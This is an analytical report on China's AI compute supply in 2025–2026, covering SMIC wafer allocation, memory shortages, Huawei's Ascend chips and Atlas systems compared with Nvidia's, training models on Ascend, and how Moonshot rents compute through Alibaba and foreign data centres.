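The main Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, which mostly makes ordinary computer memory and has to convert production lines to HBM. The state's chip fund invested $2 billion in the company. In 2024, CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of equipment because it expected US sanctions, which did not come. Epoch AI, using SemiAnalysis estimates, expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028.

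Huawei has designed around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR probably uses slower, more plentiful memory similar to that in phones. It is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT gets the HBM and suits writing the answer, when the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every new token.

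Memory has also become more expensive. 虎嗅, citing Reuters, reports that the price of a 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 (about 12,000 dollars), and that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months.

### Who gets the wafers

In July 2026 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%* put Huawei's share of SMIC's N+2 capacity at 43 per cent and that of Cambricon, the largest Chinese AI chip start-up, at 11 per cent. The contributor, who writes under a pen name, cites no source for these shares, and the numbers in the article conflict. It says Huawei receives 15,000 of 70,000 wafers a month, which is 21 per cent; 15,000 would be 43 per cent of 35,000. Cambricon's share is 11 per cent in the title and 14 per cent further down.

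The article also forecasts that 70,000 wafers a month will produce 2.6 million AI chips a year for all designers. That is about three chips per wafer, or a few more because 70,000 is a year-end target. The example above gives 11 per wafer even at a yield of 20 per cent. Most of the wafers may go to phone chips, or the forecast may allow for the memory shortage, but the article doesn't explain the difference, so its exact shares are not usable as evidence.

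The ranking is more credible because better reporting supports it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that shortages were so severe that the authorities had begun to intervene in how SMIC distributed its output, trying to put Huawei first (Magzter's *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China*). Three months later, two people told *Nikkei Asia* that central and local governments played key roles in deciding how much capacity each designer received. Huawei had the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head, the server maker Sugon, and then smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

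Both newspapers relied on unnamed people, and neither described how officials intervene. Officials could give SMIC direct orders or work through its state shareholders. Huawei would probably get priority even without government help, since it is the largest customer for these lines and has worked closely with SMIC on the process. The reports are good evidence that the government helps allocate SMIC's production, but they don't show how different the result would be if SMIC decided alone.

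More capacity may ease the competition for SMIC's production. TrendForce relayed a report in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, which would leave more for smaller designers. Three new plants intended to supply Huawei could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time, though Huawei denied planning a factory of its own. *Nikkei Asia* also reports that Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has begun working on advanced chips at the government's request, with some technical help from Huawei.

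The shortage is profitable for SMIC. In the second quarter of 2026 its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity and it was raising prices (James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter its profit more than doubled and its revenue reached a record 3.19 billion dollars, 90.8 per cent of it from China (Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*). These figures cover all of SMIC's products, many of them simple chips made on older lines. But US controls have left Chinese designers who used to order from TSMC or Samsung with few alternatives, and they now compete for SMIC's wafers.

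### Ascend chips against Nvidia's

The table compares the two versions of the Ascend 950 with the B300, a current Nvidia chip that US rules bar from China. The figures are from Epoch AI and Converge Digest.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations a second (trillion) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 1.6 | 4 | 8 |
| Data sent to other chips (terabytes a second) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

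The B300 calculates almost seven times as fast as either Ascend chip, but its memory is only twice as fast as the 950DT's, so the gap is smaller in work that depends mainly on memory, such as generating answers. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. In practice, Nvidia's more mature software widens the gap.

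With 8-bit numbers, Huawei's Ascend 950DT is half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei intends to double the speed with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in late 2028. It has moved one version of the 960 forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia is improving faster, and Epoch AI expects the gap per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. SMIC's processes will improve only slightly by then, so Huawei will have to get most of its gains from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which increase the risk of losing chips to defects.

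### The 8,192-chip Atlas 950

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. The Atlas 950, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 Ascend chips to work on the same model. It has 128 computing racks and covers about 1,000 square metres, according to TahawulTech. Huawei claims it has 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable Rubin system, which has 72 chips. The Atlas uses 114 times as many, so by Huawei's own comparison each of its chips has about one-seventeenth the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

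In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can exchange data with one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do that for 8,192 chips, so it connects them in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups in the full system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through links that many other chips share.

A "mixture-of-experts" model suits this arrangement. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores and runs only a small part of the model. The chips exchange frequent but tiny messages, so the speed of each link matters less. A model that often moves large amounts of data across the whole system would run much worse. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that outsiders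 would need to judge how well the Atlas 950 handles such work.

The design uses a lot of electricity. About 1,200 B300s have the same rated 4-bit speed as the Atlas 950's 8,192 Ascend chips. To use no more power than the B300s, each Ascend would have to draw no more than about a seventh as much as a B300, which is not plausible for a chip made with an older process. At an assumed 500 watts each, the Ascend chips would draw about 4 megawatts, before cooling and networking. A system with so many cables, switches and optical parts also breaks down more often. Using more electricity to make up for weaker chips still makes sense for Huawei, because Chinese provinces with spare power can supply the electricity more easily than SMIC can supply better chips.

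Smaller systems are already in use, and Huawei had delivered more than 1,000 of them to over 370 customers by September 2026. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identifies them as built from the older 910C. If each has 384 chips, like the best-known model, they contain about 384,000 chips. The Atlas 950 is less proven. The version that Huawei planned to show at a conference in Jinan in October had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full number, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026).

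### The platform firms' chips and the listed start-ups

Alibaba and Baidu design their own AI chips, which would free them from buying Huawei's. But Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's chip subsidiary Kunlunxin both rely on SMIC's N+2 process, so they compete with Huawei for wafers. Alibaba also uses Cambricon's chips for inference in its cloud and is developing new ones with Cambricon, which competes with T-Head for the same production lines.

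Kunlunxin used to depend on Samsung to make its chips. In May 2026 it failed to get onto a Chinese list of "secure and reliable" AI chips for that reason, according to a report by The Information that 钛媒体 cites. It is now moving production to SMIC, which makes its supply safer from US action and puts more pressure on SMIC's capacity. In June it began a share sale in Hong Kong, aiming for a valuation of $50 billion, more than its parent Baidu was worth. Investors reportedly had to promise to buy chips worth three to seven times their investment.

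ByteDance is reportedly designing a chip too, but in 2026 it mattered more as a buyer. It turned to Iluvatar CoreX, a much smaller designer. An unnamed industry source in the 钛媒体 article says this was because Huawei could not deliver and Cambricon had only just resumed supply. A small designer can therefore win a very large customer if it has chips in stock.

Investors have put a lot of money into such companies. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren listed in Hong Kong a month later. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that Biren's revenue grew almost twentyfold to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, though from a base of only about $9 million. According to 钛媒体, these three companies and Iluvatar together shipped 258,000 chips in 2025, while Huawei shipped 812,000. Patel and colleagues independently put Huawei's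 total at 805,000.

Money from a share sale can pay for engineers and new designs, but it can't buy wafers that SMIC lacks the capacity to make. Donnie Teng, an analyst at Nomura, told *Nikkei Asia* that the future of these companies depends on their access to advanced domestic production. Even Cambricon may struggle to get enough. It reportedly wanted to ship 500,000 chips in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025, but TrendForce doubted that it could get the capacity. Tom's Hardware points out that SMIC can give Cambricon more capacity only by changing its commitments to other important customers.

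### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Forecasts of Huawei's production in 2026 range from 250,000 chips to more than 5 million. The range includes an estimate by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and a plan that Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* describes the plan.

| Source | Ascend chips in 2026 | Assumption |
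|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | only Chinese-made HBM |
| Bloomberg | 600,000 of the 910C alone | Huawei's own plan |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | all likely sources of memory |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million | deliberately generous to Huawei |
| Patel and colleagues | over 5 million | no shortage of HBM |

The lowest and highest figures come from the same authors, and memory accounts for the whole difference between them. Epoch AI's forecast is also closer to their low figure than it seems, because it expects only 240,000 chips in 2026 to use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 would use what remains of the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in during 2025, 80,000 would use newly smuggled memory, and 750,000 would be 950PRs, which need no HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models ten days before Eric Xu presented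 Huawei's 950PR in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025).

Bloomberg also reported that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. Some readers may mistake this for the number of chips, but each 910C contains two dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for at most 800,000 910Cs.

The forecasts agree much more closely on how Huawei compares with Nvidia. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, about 4 per cent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations also arrives at about 4 per cent for 2026, and at 2 per cent for 2027 even if Huawei makes four million chips. Epoch AI's figure of 1 per cent for 2028, or about a million H100-equivalents, covers only chips with Chinese HBM. The comparable figure for 2026 is about 120,000 rather than 880,000, so Epoch AI expects this part of Huawei's production to grow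 about eightfold.

The 2028 forecast could be too low if Huawei keeps making chips with slower memory, though its published plans don't include any. Epoch AI calculates that even if smuggled HBM were ten times the domestic supply, which is implausible, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. The forecasts are not fully independent, because Epoch AI bases its memory estimates on SemiAnalysis data. Patel and colleagues and the Council on Foreign Relations also argue for keeping or tightening US controls, and evidence that Huawei is far behind supports their case that the controls work.

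The number of chips Chinese developers can get matters more to them than Nvidia's output. Huawei says leading Chinese labs now need clusters of about 200,000 chips to train their largest models. One such cluster would take more than an eighth of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

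## Training and running models on Huawei chips

A lab that obtains Ascend chips still has to make its models run well on them, which is harder for training than for inference. DeepSeek and Zhipu both had large models running on Ascend in early 2026. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model on Ascend in 2025, but a year later the food-delivery company Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on Chinese chips.

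### Why moving to Ascend is hard

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that uses small programs called kernels to perform each operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia has spent almost twenty years building kernels and tools for its CUDA platform. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) explains that Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has its own kernel library, compiler and communication software. To run on Huawei's Ascend chips, vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users, needs a separate version that replaces large parts of the original and lacks some of its features.

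Common operations have fast Ascend kernels, but labs keep inventing new operations that don't yet have them. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured the difference when it further trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026). Ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chip's matrix unit busy at least 85 per cent of the time. V4's new attention method, which selects the relevant earlier parts of a text, took about a quarter of the computing time and spent most of that time moving data rather than calculating.

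Memory was another problem. Each processor in the cluster had 64 gigabytes, so the engineers at first had to split layers of the model across four processors, which then had to keep combining their partial results. Communication took 52 per cent of the processors' working time. Only a seventh of that was traffic between the model's experts, and much of the rest came from splitting the model up.

Computers round numbers, so adding the same million numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The difference is usually harmless, but it makes real bugs hard to spot, and even a small bug can ruin a training run weeks later. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek can make its new kernels match hand-written Nvidia ones to the last bit. Checking for an exact match is much harder across two makes of chip.

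Chip failures can also interrupt training. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 chips would have about 27 failures a day (50,000 ÷ (5 × 365)). The chips work in step, so one failure can stop the whole run until engineers reload the last saved copy of the model. A chip that miscalculates without stopping is worse, because the error spreads. Meituan's *LongCat Flash Chat* describes making every kernel always give exactly the same result for the same input, so that repeating a calculation exposes the faulty chip.

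### DeepSeek's failed run and V4

After the release of R1 in January 2025, the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train R2, the planned successor, on them (Olcott and Wu, 2025, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*). They said DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training, kept Huawei's for inference, and delayed R2's release.

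Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on Huawei's chips. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek delays next AI model amid Huawei chip challenges* lists instability, slow links between chips and weaker software as the causes. This account relies on one newspaper report, so outsiders can't tell whether the chips couldn't do the job or DeepSeek ran out of time.

Huawei had already trained two large models of its own on Ascend chips that spring, so the chips could handle long training runs. But Huawei could rely on the chips' designers and fit the model to the hardware. For *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), its engineers simulated about 10,000 possible model designs and picked one that suited Ascend.

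DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. V4's technical report supports a narrower claim than eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), which presented the model as a shift away from Nvidia. DeepSeek tested one technique, which overlaps calculation with communication between the model's experts, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The technique made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it was with less optimised code, but this doesn't show how Ascend compares with Nvidia. DeepSeek published the code only for Nvidia chips.

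The blogger zerofuturetech notes in *DeepSeek V4* that the report doesn't state which chips DeepSeek used for the main training run, and infers that they were Nvidia's. That is likely, given what happened with R2, but the evidence is thin. V4's use of Ascend chips for inference is documented.

The report also gives a rule for when slow links stop mattering. In V4-Pro's expert layers, each byte a chip sends comes with 6,144 operations of calculation. A chip can hide the communication behind the calculation if its speed divided by its link speed is no higher than that. An Ascend 950 can send 1 terabyte a second:

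- calculation that these links can support: 10¹² × 6,144 ≈ 6.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second
- the chip's rated 4-bit speed: 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

The links are about three times as fast as they need to be, at least between chips that exchange data at full speed. This agrees with the Shenzhen measurements, in which traffic between experts was a small part of the problem.

DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks of early access to V4 but gave Nvidia and AMD none, according to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, which cites Reuters. Chips from several Chinese makers could run the model on launch day. TrendForce notes that makers other than Nvidia had usually needed months. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's serving software handled V4 badly, and had to repair part of the software. Supporting a new model design takes work on any chip, so early access gives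 a chipmaker a head start.

### Zhipu and Meituan

Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, a fairly small image model, on Ascend chips. Some reports then claimed that GLM-5, its much larger language model, was also trained on Ascend, but according to Digital Applied, Zhipu had not said so.

The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Zhipu adapted the model to run on chips from seven Chinese makers. To fit the model's 750 billion parameters on one Huawei server, Zhipu stored most of them as 4-bit numbers. Storing all the parameters would take 1,500 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but about 375 at 4 bits. Zhipu writes that the server performed about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters", a comparison too vague to check.

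Meituan makes the boldest claim. In its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, it says it used "AI ASIC superpods", large systems of specialised AI chips, for both the full training run and deployment. The run covered more than 35 trillion tokens, and Meituan never had to go back to an earlier copy of the model. According to Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), which summarises Meituan's engineering account, more than 50,000 Chinese chips ran for over a month, and automatic fault handling cut the failure rate by more than 70 per cent.

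Meituan did not name the chipmaker. Readers inferred that it was Huawei because Meituan thanked the makers of HCCL, Huawei's communication software. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX confirmed that their hardware supports the model. This does not establish whose chips were used for training, because a chip can run a model trained on other chips.

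Everything known about the training comes from Meituan, but the finished model is easier to judge. In Meituan's own tests, it slightly outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a coding benchmark and trailed it on several others. Even if those tests overstate its ability, Meituan was able to build a useful model with Chinese chips.

### The cost in performance

Engineers measure training efficiency as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs:

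MFU = operations the model needs per second ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per chip per second)

The table's figures for Pangu Ultra, which does not use a mixture of experts, come from Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025). The LongCat-2.0 figures come from Meituan, as reported by xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. The starting value for LongCat-2.0 is calculated from a reported 1.5-fold improvement. The number of chips for V4-Pro comes from the Shenzhen city government, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

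| Model | Chips | MFU at first | MFU after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend | – | over 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | about 6,000 Ascend | 18.9% (on about 4,000) | 30.0% |
| LongCat-2.0 | over 50,000 Chinese chips | about 20% | over 30% |
| V4-Pro, further training only | at least 1,000 Ascend 910C | 11.7% | 34.2% |

Tuning made the V4-Pro system 2.9 times as fast, so without it the institute would have needed almost three times as many chips for the same speed. But the system was used for post-training, which adapts a finished model and needs far less computing than building one. The institute's published long-run stability test was also small, with 800 steps on 128 processors using V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4.

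A comparison with DeepSeek's earlier V3 model shows what remains after tuning. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800 in 2.788 million chip-hours. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and saw 14.8 trillion tokens, while LongCat-2.0 uses 48 billion and saw 35 trillion. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and assuming that Meituan's run took 30 days:

- V3: 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations ÷ 2.788 million chip-hours ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ per chip-hour
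- LongCat-2.0: 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 36 million chip-hours ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁷ per chip-hour

By a rough estimate, one of DeepSeek's H800s did four times as much useful work per hour as one of Meituan's chips. The gap is wider if Meituan's run took much longer than 30 days, and narrower if some of the 50,000 chips were idle for part of it. If Meituan used the 910C and counted its two dies as separate chips, an H800 did only about twice as much work as a whole 910C. DeepSeek also did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster.

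V3's result is about a third of the H800's 16-bit peak, close to Meituan's reported MFU. So by the end of tuning, most of the difference probably came from weaker chips rather than poor software. TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM* reports that Meituan considered memory its main bottleneck.

Neither calculation includes failed runs or experiments. Gregory Allen made this point about V3 in testimony to a US congressional committee. The omission matters more for a lab changing chips, because much of the cost of adapting comes before the successful run.

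### DeepSeek's planned data centre

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026) and Outlook Business repeat the number, but both took it from Bloomberg, which did not name its sources. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which covers another Bloomberg report on the project, states that DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan and that the size of the order was undisclosed. It places the site in Ulanqab, with part of it expected to open in late 2027 or early 2028.

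The figure of 160,000 chips is at least plausible. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each, they would cost $3.2 billion, about a fifth of what DeepSeek raised in October. At 500 watts each, they would draw 80 megawatts before cooling, a small share of the roughly one gigawatt planned for the site, and Bloomberg's sources described them as only part of its eventual capacity. In 8-bit calculations, they would equal about 80,000 H100s. The main obstacle is Huawei's production, since 160,000 chips is more than a tenth of what Epoch AI expects it to make in all of 2026.

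DeepSeek wants the chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them. It reportedly settled on this split after the R2 failure, and Chinese officials have asked companies that import the H200 to adopt the same one.

### Does scarcity make labs more efficient?

DeepSeek has greatly reduced the computing its models need, and it publishes its methods. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text. For a million-token text, DeepSeek's V4 needs about 2 per cent as much of this storage as a common older design. Competitors have adopted such methods, and GLM-5 and LongCat-2.0 both use forms of attention derived from DeepSeek's earlier work.

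It is much less clear that a shortage of chips caused this efficiency. Efficient models are cheaper for everyone to run, and labs with plenty of chips also want to get more out of them. V4's training relies on Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Leading US labs publish little about how they build their best models, so they may have found similar savings and kept them secret. If so, Chinese labs look unusually efficient partly because they publish more about their methods.

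Allen accepts that DeepSeek's progress lends some support to the view that US controls failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejects the conclusion that advanced AI no longer needs large numbers of chips.

A lab can gain from having few chips and still lose time by having to switch to a different kind, so even if scarcity encourages efficiency, that is not a reason to move to Ascend. DeepSeek developed V3's methods on Nvidia's cut-down H800. Kernels rewritten for the 910C are useless on Nvidia chips, unlike a better attention method, which saves computation on any chip. The Shenzhen institute's rewrites made V4's attention kernels only 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast.

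R2's delay is the best evidence for that loss. No lab has published how many engineer-hours it spent on adaptation, and some of the work would have been necessary on Nvidia chips too. Adaptation also takes less work as code accumulates. For example, Cambricon published its code for running V4, so the next user of its chips can build on that code.

AI may further reduce the work of adapting to Ascend chips. The Shenzhen institute built an AI agent that rewrites Ascend kernels, and in one campaign the agent made 14 of them about twice as fast on average. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes AI-developed training software for Ascend, though the models it trained on those chips had only 130 million and 1 billion parameters. If agents can do the same for very large models, labs will lose much less research time to adaptation.

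A lab could directly measure the efficiency it loses by using Huawei's Ascend chips if it trained the same model on the same data on Nvidia and Ascend clusters with equal rated speed. It would have to record engineer-hours and chip-hours for both, including failed runs. It could then try the methods its engineers invented for Ascend on the Nvidia cluster to see which also save computing there.

Meituan may come closest to having such data. Its earlier model, described in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), took 30 days to train on more than 20 trillion tokens. But the two models differ in size and design, and a fair comparison would also require knowing the number and type of chips used in both runs.

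The H200 deliveries of August 2026 offer a rough test of whether a shortage of chips itself makes labs more efficient, because ByteDance and Tencent received chips and most smaller labs apparently got none. If it does, the smaller labs should now cut the computing they need to reach a given level of performance faster than those two companies do. But the smaller labs also have less money and fewer engineers, so only a large difference would be convincing.

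## How Moonshot and other independent labs obtain compute

Moonshot has no large data centres of its own and depends mainly on chips that other companies own. Yang Zhilin, a former researcher at Google and Meta, founded the lab in early 2023. It released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but not Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

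Moonshot operates in a country where AI companies are short of chips. According to one estimate cited in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

### Chips in Alibaba's cloud and other data centres

Alibaba is Moonshot's largest known source of compute. Rooprai wrote for Reuters that, according to a Bloomberg report on 31 July, Moonshot had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, and these made up a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models. The Next Web states that Moonshot trained K3 on this cluster, but the Reuters account does not support that claim.

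The chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes both the H200 and the much weaker H20. Bloomberg's sources said they were H200s. Alibaba called this "completely groundless", but it did not deny the agreement or say which chips it supplies. The answer matters a great deal. At 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, training the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters would take:

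- on 20,000 H200s: about 9 days
- on 20,000 H20s: about 59 days

Alibaba had reason to be careful about the H200, because a US official had testified in mid-July that very few had shipped to China under licence. Having 20,000 of them in a mainland data centre would have raised questions about where they came from. The cluster's location is unknown and could be abroad.

People with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot also trained K3 on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, two Chinese companies had such chips in their data centres, despite the US ban, but neither had enough for K3. Moonshot's engineers therefore had to connect rented eight-chip servers in different data centres, which is much harder than using one large cluster.

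In November, Bloomberg described financing documents for another rental inside China. According to the summary in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), they record an August deal for 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, housed in the western computing hub of Qingyang, for 432 million yuan (65 million dollars). Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and did not take part in or approve the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot, which is suspicious but doesn't show which version was correct.

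Even if the documents are accurate, the deal came too late for K3 and covers only 256 chips. It is more useful as evidence of prices, with rent at 13.5 million yuan per server, about four and a half times the US rate by Bloomberg's estimate. Buying such a server in China cost 15 to 19 million yuan in 2026, so a lab may pay most of the purchase price to rent one.

### What US officials allege

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". The GB300 is an Nvidia Blackwell product. US rules prohibit selling it to a Chinese company without a licence, but until November 2026 they generally allowed Chinese companies to rent GB300s housed in foreign data centres.

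A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not specify whether it rented or bought them. This is reasonable evidence that Moonshot used Blackwell chips abroad. The more serious claim, that it acquired servers illegally, depends on the US government's word. Moonshot did not respond to the accusations, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with them (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Huang was trying to keep the Chinese market open.

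Kratsios also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case allegedly Claude Fable 5. Distillation can save a lab computing power because another developer has already done the training that produced the answers. According to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), Kratsios presented no evidence that Claude's answers had been used to train K3, and researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left Moonshot enough time.

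The US Commerce Department is formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot are using advanced US chips. Officials have held preliminary talks about adding Moonshot to the entity list, which restricts a company's access to US technology, according to The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. In November, researchers reported finding "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models (Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026)). Such traces may reveal which chips a lab used but can't show whether it rented them legally.

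Moonshot was still arranging foreign rentals that month. It dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre the week the United States announced its new rule on remote access, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The deal was more than twice the value of the disputed one in Qingyang.

### Investment that returns as cloud fees

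Moonshot pays for compute mostly with investors' money. The research firm Sacra lists these funding rounds:

| Date | Money raised | Value of Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | $3.3 billion |
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| May 2026 | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |

Alibaba led Moonshot's February 2024 funding round and has invested 800 million dollars in the company in total, according to Sina's *据报月之暗面与阿里达成2万张英伟达芯片协议 阿里巴巴-W早盘涨超7%* (2026). The article puts Alibaba's stake at roughly 15 per cent, worth about 5 billion dollars, but gives no source for its figures.

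Alibaba expects the companies it invests in to use its cloud, Bloomberg reported. If it invests $100 in a lab and the lab spends $60 of that on Alibaba's cloud, Alibaba keeps its shares in the lab and gets $60 in revenue, out of which it covers the cost of running the chips. Money the lab raises from other investors also becomes revenue for Alibaba when the lab spends it on Alibaba's cloud.

Neither company has published what Moonshot pays. At an assumed price of 2 dollars an hour for each chip, the reported cluster would cost:

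20,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $350 million a year

Alibaba would then recover its investment in less than two and a half years. The price would be lower if the chips are H20s. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions and contracts, was just above 200 million dollars in May, so other investors would probably cover much of the rent.

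Deals like this can make demand for a cloud look stronger than it is, because the cloud company is partly funding its own customer. This matters less when chips are scarce, since Alibaba could easily have rented the same chips to someone else. Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, and its prospectus should show how much it pays Alibaba, a large shareholder.

### Alibaba as shareholder, landlord and competitor

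Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, which compete with Kimi. Kimi K3 surpassed Qwen on important measures, and Bloomberg reported that some Alibaba employees were disappointed by this because Moonshot had similar training resources.

Alibaba has conflicting incentives in supplying Moonshot. It keeps all of Qwen's profit and has a claim to only about 15 per cent of Moonshot's, so it loses money when a customer switches from Qwen to Kimi, unless Moonshot's cloud fees make up the difference. But its stake in Moonshot has gained about 4.2 billion dollars on paper, and cutting off Moonshot's chips would endanger that gain. No report shows that Alibaba has withheld computing power from Moonshot. It supplied the 20,000 chips even though its own Qwen team was also short of chips.

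A platform firm can hurt a lab in which it owns no stake. Drawing on unnamed interviews, *Part II* from the newsletter aiproem relays stories that ByteDance took over chips that suppliers had promised to others and paid the penalties for the broken contracts. Some start-ups reportedly ended up with fewer chips than before, and penalty payments may cover a lab's financial losses but not its lost months of training.

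Moonshot can protect itself by using several suppliers, and it has powerful shareholders besides Alibaba, including Tencent. But avoiding Alibaba altogether would be difficult. Alibaba and Tencent both invested in Zhipu in 2023, and Gulf News reported in early 2024 that Alibaba's chairman, Joseph Tsai, had said its cloud hosts half of China's generative AI firms. In August 2026 Alibaba began renting out large systems built with its own M890 chips (TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Makes Its M890 AI Supernode Available in China* (2026)). These add to the supply, but a lab that adapts its software to them will find it harder to switch to another supplier.

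### The shortage of spring 2026

In early 2026, after AI agents such as OpenClaw had become widespread, Chinese developers ran short of chips for inference. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said such agents need tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, weekly token use in April was seven to eight times that of a year earlier.

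Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported the consequences on 21 April. The dates and figures below come from an AI-generated summary that Caixin published with the article.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January | Zhipu | limited sales of its coding subscription to 20% of the earlier level |
| Spring Festival (February) | ByteDance | disabled a phone feature of its Doubao assistant |
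| February and March | Zhipu | raised prices |
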